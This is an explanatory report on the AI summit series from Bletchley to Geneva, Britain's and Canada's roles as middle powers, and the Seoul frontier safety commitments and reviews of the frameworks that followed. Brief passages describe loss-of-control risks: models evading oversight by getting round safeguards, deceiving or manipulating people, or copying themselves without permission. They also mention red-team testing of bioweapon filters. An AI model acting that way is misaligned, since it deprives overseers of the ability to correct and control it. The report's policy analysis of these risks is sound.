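# The AI summits and the part of Britain and Canada in international AI safety diplomacy

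## What are the AI summits, and what is a middle power?

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre. South Korea, France and India have each held one since. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Governments have endorsed a joint text at every summit so far, but none of these texts is legally binding.

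Most of the governments that attend the summits are middle powers, which means they cannot set the terms of world politics alone but can influence them through expertise, markets, diplomacy and coalitions. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and the summits are one of the few places where other governments can press their views on how those companies and the American and Chinese governments handle the risks.

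### The series

The number of endorsers depends on which list is used and when, because countries can join later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. In Seoul, leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries for the leaders' text and 27 for the ministers' text, with the European Union on both lists. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, is on neither Seoul list.

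The Paris summit has the most confusing count of signatories. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued by the Élysée, the French president's office, on the second day, ends with 73 numbered signatories. Estonia appears twice, and UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face are listed alongside the states. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) omits such organisations and adds Cambodia, listing 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

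India's electronics and IT ministry counted 88 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration on 21 February 2026 and 91 a few days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By 31 May the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The list includes the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

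Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced at the New Delhi meeting that Geneva would host the next summit, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates. The UAE will host the summit after that, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

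| Date | Place | Official name | Main text | Endorsers | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand since 23 October 2024 | UK government |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU (May 2024) | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
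| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (2025) | Prime Minister of Canada |
| February 2026 (leaders met on the 19th) | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency (31 May 2026) | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
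| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | To come | To come | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | To come | To come | To come | Sharjah 24 |

### How a summit text comes about

The host decides what a summit is about. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives that summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of the most advanced AI. France chose five themes for the Paris summit, including the future of work, and involved some 30 countries and international institutions beforehand, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The host also circulates a draft declaration, which officials from the invited governments negotiate in the weeks before the summit.

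Papers from the Council of the European Union, where the EU's member governments meet, show how early the wording of a summit statement settles. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, all member states had agreed that the European Commission should endorse the statement on the Union's behalf. Italy attached a note reserving the right to decide later whether to join a platform for public-interest AI, one of the initiatives in the text, because it had too few details about the platform. The version circulated the next day, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had "a minor update in the title".

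The same thing happened a year later. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised Indian draft dated 10 February 2026, with the number of countries left blank and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. Apart from those blanks, it differs from the final declaration only in spelling and minor grammar, so the leaders who gathered on 19 February endorsed wording that was at least nine days old. Observers expected the declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on the Saturday, by which time both the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Since the wording had hardly changed, the last days were presumably spent collecting endorsements.

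A government that wants a particular sentence in a summit text therefore has to get it in early, through the host. By the time leaders arrive, their main remaining choice is whether to endorse the text. Britain and the United States did not endorse the one from Paris.

The AI summits have no permanent staff to carry on the work between meetings, unlike the UN climate conferences, which have a standing secretariat in Bonn. Each host government builds its own team. For Geneva, the Swiss government has put its environment and communications ministry in charge, together with the foreign and economic ministries, and estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The limited continuity between summits comes from choosing hosts in advance and sharing the chair. The UK government (2023) announced during the Bletchley summit that participants had confirmed the next hosts. Britain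 then co-chaired Seoul, India co-chaired Paris before hosting its own summit, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) that informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. They want a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, a two-track model of participation, and technical meetings alongside the large public ones. The present arrangement appeals to hosts because they can focus a summit on the subject they care about, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking at each summit what became of the promises made at the last. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, has said that Switzerland wants to establish stable and effective processes for the dialogue, but he did not promise a secretariat (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global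 AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026).

### Four terms from the summit texts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", and they included narrower systems with similarly dangerous abilities. Because the definition is relative, governments don't have to amend it when a stronger model appears, but a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as later ones overtake it.

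A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act. The usual example, which also appears in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, is a model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A developer might decide that a model reaches the threshold if it gives real help to a group trying to make such a weapon, test each new model for that ability, and decide in advance how to respond if one has it, such as by strengthening safeguards or not releasing the model. Ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, but set none themselves.

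Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. The Bletchley governments referred only briefly to "unintended issues of control". Six months later, the Seoul ministers said more specifically that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without anyone's permission.

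An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched one in 2023, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the world's first. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the institute's three core functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments and others. These functions did not include the power to block a model's release. Britain renamed the body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Canada has the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

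### What a declaration, a standard and a treaty require of a state

A declaration is a political promise. Canada, for example, endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which included a plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. If Canada had then done nothing, other governments, journalists and its own opposition could have criticised it, but no court could have heard a complaint and no inspector could have demanded documents. Indian officials repeated the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" in their own text. Governments still take care over declarations because of the possible damage to their reputations. Otherwise, Italy would not have filed a reservation, and Britain and the United States would have had little reason to stay off the Paris list.

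A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. ISO cannot oblige anyone to adopt a standard, but a law or contract can. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Another member could bring a trade case against Canada over a product rule that ignored such a standard, but not over a failure to make AI safe.

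No AI summit has produced a treaty, which would bind the states that ratified it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, which the Seoul ministers mentioned, a party must declare its chemical weapons, destroy them and admit international inspectors. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but did not ratify it, so it does not have to declare any weapons or admit inspectors. Even a state that has ratified the convention may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the inspectors cannot force a state that cheats to comply.

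### Middle powers and the gap in scale

Canadian diplomats called their country a "middle power" in the 1940s, when they argued that a state's voice in the new international bodies should reflect what it contributed. In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), the political scientist Robert Keohane defined a middle power as a state whose leaders believe that it cannot act effectively alone but may affect the whole system through a small group or an international institution. Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal, in *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), instead identified middle powers by their conduct, specifically their preference for multilateral solutions and compromise. Other scholars rank states by economic and military weight and call those below the top middle powers.

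Britain is a middle power on some of these tests and not on others. It has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with a veto, so it ranks among the great powers. London is also home to Google DeepMind, a leading developer of frontier AI. But Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, Alphabet, and Britain's veto gives it no control over American data centres. Keohane's test seems more useful for AI, and Britain is a middle power by that test. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper that compares Britain with South Korea, classes both as middle powers and the European Union, the United States and China as major powers.

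The objection to calling Canada a middle power is that the category is too broad. Canada belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies, has some of AI's best-known researchers, and is home to Cohere, a company that trains its own language models. The label also fits Chile and Kenya, so it doesn't capture much of this. Discussions of AI usually separate the United States and China from all other countries, and the others are grouped together more because they trail those two than because they resemble each other.

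That distance is large. The American think tank Brookings, in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), cites a Stanford University AI Index estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China. An earlier edition of the index put 2024 investment at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money and so understates China's strength. In a count of notable AI models from 2025, which Brookings takes from South Korea's science ministry, the United States had 59, China 35 and South Korea eight.

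Spending on computing shows the same gap. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The total of €30 billion, or about $35 billion, is a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in a year.

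Countries that rely on American models can also lose access to them at short notice. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including those in allied countries, until the US government lifted the controls.

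## Why did Britain call the first summit, and what did it agree?

In March 2023 the British government thought it was too early to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Its policy paper that month left AI to existing regulators and warned that special rules for these models could stifle innovation. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on the dangers of these models, though he still had no plans to regulate them.

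### What changed in the spring of 2023

The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak took office, and by early 2023 the chatbot had 100 million monthly users. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, later explained the timing to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024. Models that cost more to train tended to be more capable, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do, and they would probably offer it to almost anyone. The government wanted to hold the summit before those models arrived.

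Scientists and executives were also warning publicly about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes two open letters that drew particular attention. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

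Those three executives had also met Sunak in May. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London, on the ethical use of AI, in 2018. But critics who later complained that the industry had too much influence over the event could point to the companies' part in reviving the idea.

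Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before he met President Joe Biden at the White House. He hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). The following week he told technology leaders in London that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The summit produced neither a regulator nor a research centre of that kind.

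Meanwhile the government changed the purpose of its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had created to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of reliable models. In June Sunak put Hogarth, who had just called for a pause in AI development, in charge of the taskforce and turned it towards safety research. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines and gave it the same freedom to act quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and converted it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit.

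Brexit gave ministers a further motive. They claimed in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act faster on AI. A week before the summit, Olivia O'Sullivan of the London think tank Chatham House said that the United States leads in innovation, China has industrial strength and its own advanced AI industry, and the EU is the world's largest regulator. She said Britain was looking for a role in governing the technology because, like most countries, it belongs to none of these blocs. Ritchie and colleagues likewise write that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Britain could organise a summit without any of these.

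Britain also had an economic motive. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued that a reputation for safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" on safety, but he also asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He proposed to build up the government's ability to test models and leave regulation for later.

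### The agenda and the guest list

The UK government set five objectives for the summit in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for further international work, and measures that individual organisations should take. It also wanted to find areas for joint research, including model evaluation, and to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

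Officials concentrated on the risks of misuse, such as a cyber or biological attack that AI makes easier, and loss of control over AI. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to national governments. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, called this "an already crowded space" in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), and said that frontier risks were only part of the problem.

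More than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla among the signatories. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of algorithms, being refused loans because of their postcodes, and living under biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, added that British public bodies were using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *AI Safety Summit* that wealthy interests were already promoting frontier risks, and that a government could have acted as a counterweight.

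Clifford told the MPs that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks. He considered bias and electoral interference safety problems too, and said that the summit had included sessions on them. The first day's programme did cover election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality.

The reply is more convincing for the international agenda than for domestic policy. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, were already dealing with bias and discrimination, so another general meeting might have added little. But at home the government was relying on existing regulators and proposing no new AI law, so the assurance that someone else was handling the matter did not help a worker dismissed by an algorithm. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the MPs' committee, made a similar complaint after the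 summit. PoliticsHome reported him as saying that his committee regarded existential risk as one of twelve risks, and asking what the government would do about those of the "here and now".

The government limited the summit to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Camrose admitted that the size of Bletchley Park had also limited the numbers, though he thought a small meeting had advantages. Officials held events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK to hear from more people. Hare argued in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that these events could not replace the expertise of trade unions, human rights groups and children's organisations, and described civil society as "noticeably absent".

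The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) only partly supports her claim. It has 46 entries under "academia and civil society", including the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which both signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the rest are universities, learned societies and research institutes. The list includes no trade unions, although unions helped organise the letter and represent many of the people who use AI at work or may lose their jobs to it.

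The attendee list has 40 industry bodies, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Clifford defended inviting companies in posts that Tech Monitor quoted, saying that a meeting about frontier risk ought to include those building the most powerful models. He had a practical point, because governments could not test a model without the developer's help. But the list went well beyond frontier developers and included the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the defence company Helsing.

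Some researchers suspected the large companies of exaggerating the danger. They thought fear of AI would lead governments to adopt rules that only rich companies could afford to follow, holding back smaller rivals and developers who publish their models openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a few American and Chinese companies would control AI if the companies' campaign succeeded (Hemmadi, 2023, *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*). Meta publishes many of its models, so it also had an interest in the outcome.

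### The invitation to China

The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. Several Conservatives who favoured a harder line towards Beijing opposed it, and the subject became more sensitive after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. (Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.) According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but was unsure whether Beijing would accept the invitation. Camrose warned that leaving China out could produce two separate approaches to frontier risk and put everyone in greater danger.

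The organisers settled the matter by dividing the programme. China took part in all of the first day, when Wu Zhaohui of its science ministry spoke on stage alongside British and American ministers. On the second day Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a ministerial meeting that included China, while Sunak chaired a separate session on testing for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries. Clifford denied that any quarrel with the Chinese delegation had led to the separate sessions, and told MPs that the organisers had planned them early on.

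He gave two reasons for keeping China out of the testing session. The first was security, since the governments would be discussing intrusive tests with partners they already trusted on such matters. The second was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. One MP, Aaron Bell, pointed out that this could change, and it has. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek now publish models that people worldwide can download and run, so the second reason no longer holds.

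### What governments endorsed in the Bletchley Declaration

Governments published the declaration on the first day. It begins with the benefits of AI for health, education and science, then acknowledges present concerns such as fairness, privacy, bias and human rights. It therefore mentions the issues raised by critics of the agenda, but mostly just lists them as things that should be addressed.

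In the more specific passages on frontier AI, governments named deliberate misuse and problems of control as the main sources of risk. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that makes disinformation worse. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. Their reason was that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict.

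The governments declared that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They encouraged these companies to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not specify which tests a company should run, who should check the results or what should happen if a model failed.

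Governments also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them, but recognised that national approaches might differ. That qualification allowed both the EU, which was preparing a detailed AI law, and Britain, which was not, to endorse the same text.

The declaration leaves out several difficult subjects. It sets no level of capability at which a developer should stop, and it does not mention military AI. It also does not mention open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for anyone to use and modify, although Clifford told MPs that this was one of the hardest issues in the negotiations and roundtables. Supporters of open models argue that they let outsiders inspect powerful systems and keep a few American companies from controlling them. Critics respond that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded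 it. Because the participants disagreed on such issues, fewer of them would probably have endorsed a more detailed text.

Clifford conceded that the declaration had to be "relatively high-level", and said that in the summer he would have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Ritchie and colleagues think the declaration is important because all the leading AI nations, including the United States and China, jointly committed for the first time to address global AI risk. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that attended the summit, but they are right that the list of signatories was unusual.

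### Testing by governments

Sunak's smaller session on the second day produced a separate text. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

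The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. These evaluations were to look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing, develop common methods and, when it was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. Developers remained responsible for running their own safety tests.

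Clifford told MPs that testing by companies was not enough. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, largely with its own staff, which he thought was responsible. But companies lack governments' secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats. OpenAI also had few serious competitors at the time. Now that several companies were racing to sell similar products, each month of testing would cost them money.

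He also said that government testers need at least the same kind of access to a model as the public will have. If a company plans to offer a model only through a chatbot, testers can test the chatbot, but if customers will be able to adapt the model with their own data, known as fine-tuning, testers have to test that too. A model that anyone will be able to download needs the most thorough testing. Britain had also arranged for companies not to record what its testers typed, so that their questions about building weapons would not be used to train later models.

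In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak went further than the text by calling it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to do this with their next generation of models. In the text, governments and companies only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and most of the specific points concern what governments "plan" to do. The companies did not promise to hand over any model by a certain date, give testers enough time, or hold back a model that did badly.

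The text also favours countries that are home to AI companies. Governments took on a role in testing models "developed within their countries", and in 2023 most of those models were developed in the United States. Countries such as Australia and Singapore would depend largely on results that others chose to share, although under the text every government remained responsible for protecting its citizens from models used on its territory.

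*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), a favourable assessment, says that 28 governments, including China, Brazil and India, joined the testing commitment. None of those three is on the official list. Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that had helped the British prepare the summit, so the mistake shows how easily even participants could confuse the broad declaration with the narrower testing commitment.

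### The scientific report

At their meeting, which China attended, ministers agreed to support a report on what scientists know about frontier AI. Sunak had proposed the report the week before, modelling it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists assess climate research for governments. Clifford said the comparison did not fit in every respect.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Under the plan in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), a group of leading academics would support him, representatives of the participating countries would advise, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The work would summarise existing research without producing any new research, and would make no policy recommendations.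 The first edition was due before the next summit, and the project became the International AI Safety Report.

The ban on recommendations probably made the report easier to support. China and the United States could agree to have scientists summarise the evidence without first agreeing on what to do about it. Countries without AI companies could nominate experts on the same terms as other countries, unlike in the testing session.

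François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, represented Canada and chaired a roundtable on global safety risks. Canada endorsed the declaration, joined the smaller group on testing and supported the scientific report. Champagne saw a need for action at home and abroad, and told Hemmadi's newspaper, The Logic, that governments needed "to converge". The Canadian model developer Cohere attended the summit but was not among the companies listed in the testing text.

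### The American announcements

The United States used the same week to make its own claim to leadership. On Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies developing systems more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. It also covered several subjects that the British agenda had played down, including discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. The order's stated purpose was to ensure that "America leads the way", a phrase that LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* quoted alongside Sunak's own ambition.

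On Wednesday, as the summit opened, the United States launched its own AI safety institute in the Commerce Department, and Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London, about 50 miles from Bletchley Park. She joined Sunak's session the next day. Sunak presented the two institutes as a joint achievement, and the American one gave Britain an official partner in the country where most frontier companies are based. But Britain relied on those companies to volunteer information that the United States could now demand by law.

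Cuéllar suggests that the summit spurred the Americans to act faster. The timing fits, although the US government was already working on AI policy and would have had its own reasons to issue the executive order. The order undercut Sunak's hope of making Britain the home of AI safety regulation, since he had no comparable rule to offer. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" for warning the public of grave dangers while refusing to rush into legislation. But the American advantage was insecure because a later president could revoke the order, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

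## What was promised at Seoul, and were the promises kept?

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. At Bletchley, four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In Seoul, companies made more specific promises in writing and accepted the Paris summit of February 2025 as their deadline.

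### Who agreed to what

Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The leaders represented the European Union and the ten countries from Sunak's testing session at Bletchley, including Britain and Canada. In the Seoul Declaration they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and noted the companies' promises.

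The same leaders attached a Seoul Statement of Intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. In the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they say they may share information about models, monitor incidents and exchange tests. They also wanted an international network of institutes, which they launched that November.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of the second day has a longer list of signatories, including Britain, Canada, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It contains the governments' most specific promise, to work on shared risk thresholds. China, which had been invited only to the ministers' day, did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, but did not explain why China did not sign.

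The companies made their promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. The copy in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names 16 organisations. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. By February 2025, Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China had also joined, bringing the total to 20.

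Some technology companies also issued a *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. It is easy to confuse with the safety commitments, but it deals more broadly with building up the AI industry and supporting social progress.

### What the companies promised

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it enough. They had to explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. A note to the text adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

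Next, the company had to say how it would keep risks below its thresholds. It might change how the model behaves or guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It could continue developing or deploying the model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

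Suppose a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and so crosses the company's threshold. The company adds filters that block such requests, then asks outside experts to try to get round them. If the experts keep succeeding and the company has no better safeguard, it must not release the model.

The remaining promises concern accountability. Companies agreed to assign staff and resources to this work, to report publicly on it, and to explain how outsiders are involved in checking it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but had to share more with their home governments. They had to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

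The weak point is that each company chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The text encourages companies to consult governments and outside evaluators but gives neither a veto.

### How many companies published a framework

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the Seoul promises, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Nine more had followed by March 2025 (METR, 2025). An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has only 11 frameworks because NVIDIA had not yet published one, and it marks xAI's as a draft.

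Twelve of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original 16, had a framework within weeks of the deadline. IBM published a summary of its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a description of safety for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing that METR could list.

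The number of companies with published frameworks then stopped growing. Many months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed the same six companies as still lacking one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), still found no framework from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

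A company without a framework could argue that the commitments apply only to frontier models and that it builds none. That may be a reasonable argument for Samsung or Inflection AI, but the promise to publish had no such exception. A company could have kept it with a short document explaining why its models fall below the frontier.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), seventeen Chinese companies made their own voluntary commitments in 2024, including to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but outsiders cannot compare baselines that are unpublished.

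### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is only part of the promise, and reviewers have been much less impressed by what the frameworks contain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was among the first to grade the frameworks. It concluded that companies had fallen short, though it credited many, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

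Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed review, for the non-profit SaferAI. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on every criterion. Two researchers gave the scores and two others checked them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

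These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, so a company could score 30% and still have done what it promised. The reviewers call their benchmark aspirational, and aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. The reviewers also judged only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

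Several of their findings bear directly on the Seoul wording, however. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. That is hard to reconcile with the note that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The commitments also call for explicit processes, but most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Seven of the 12 do not mention internal audit.

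Cohere scored low partly because it chose to leave out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves without permission. It considers the research on these dangers immature. Ministers in Seoul, including Canada's, had named self-copying models as a possible severe risk.

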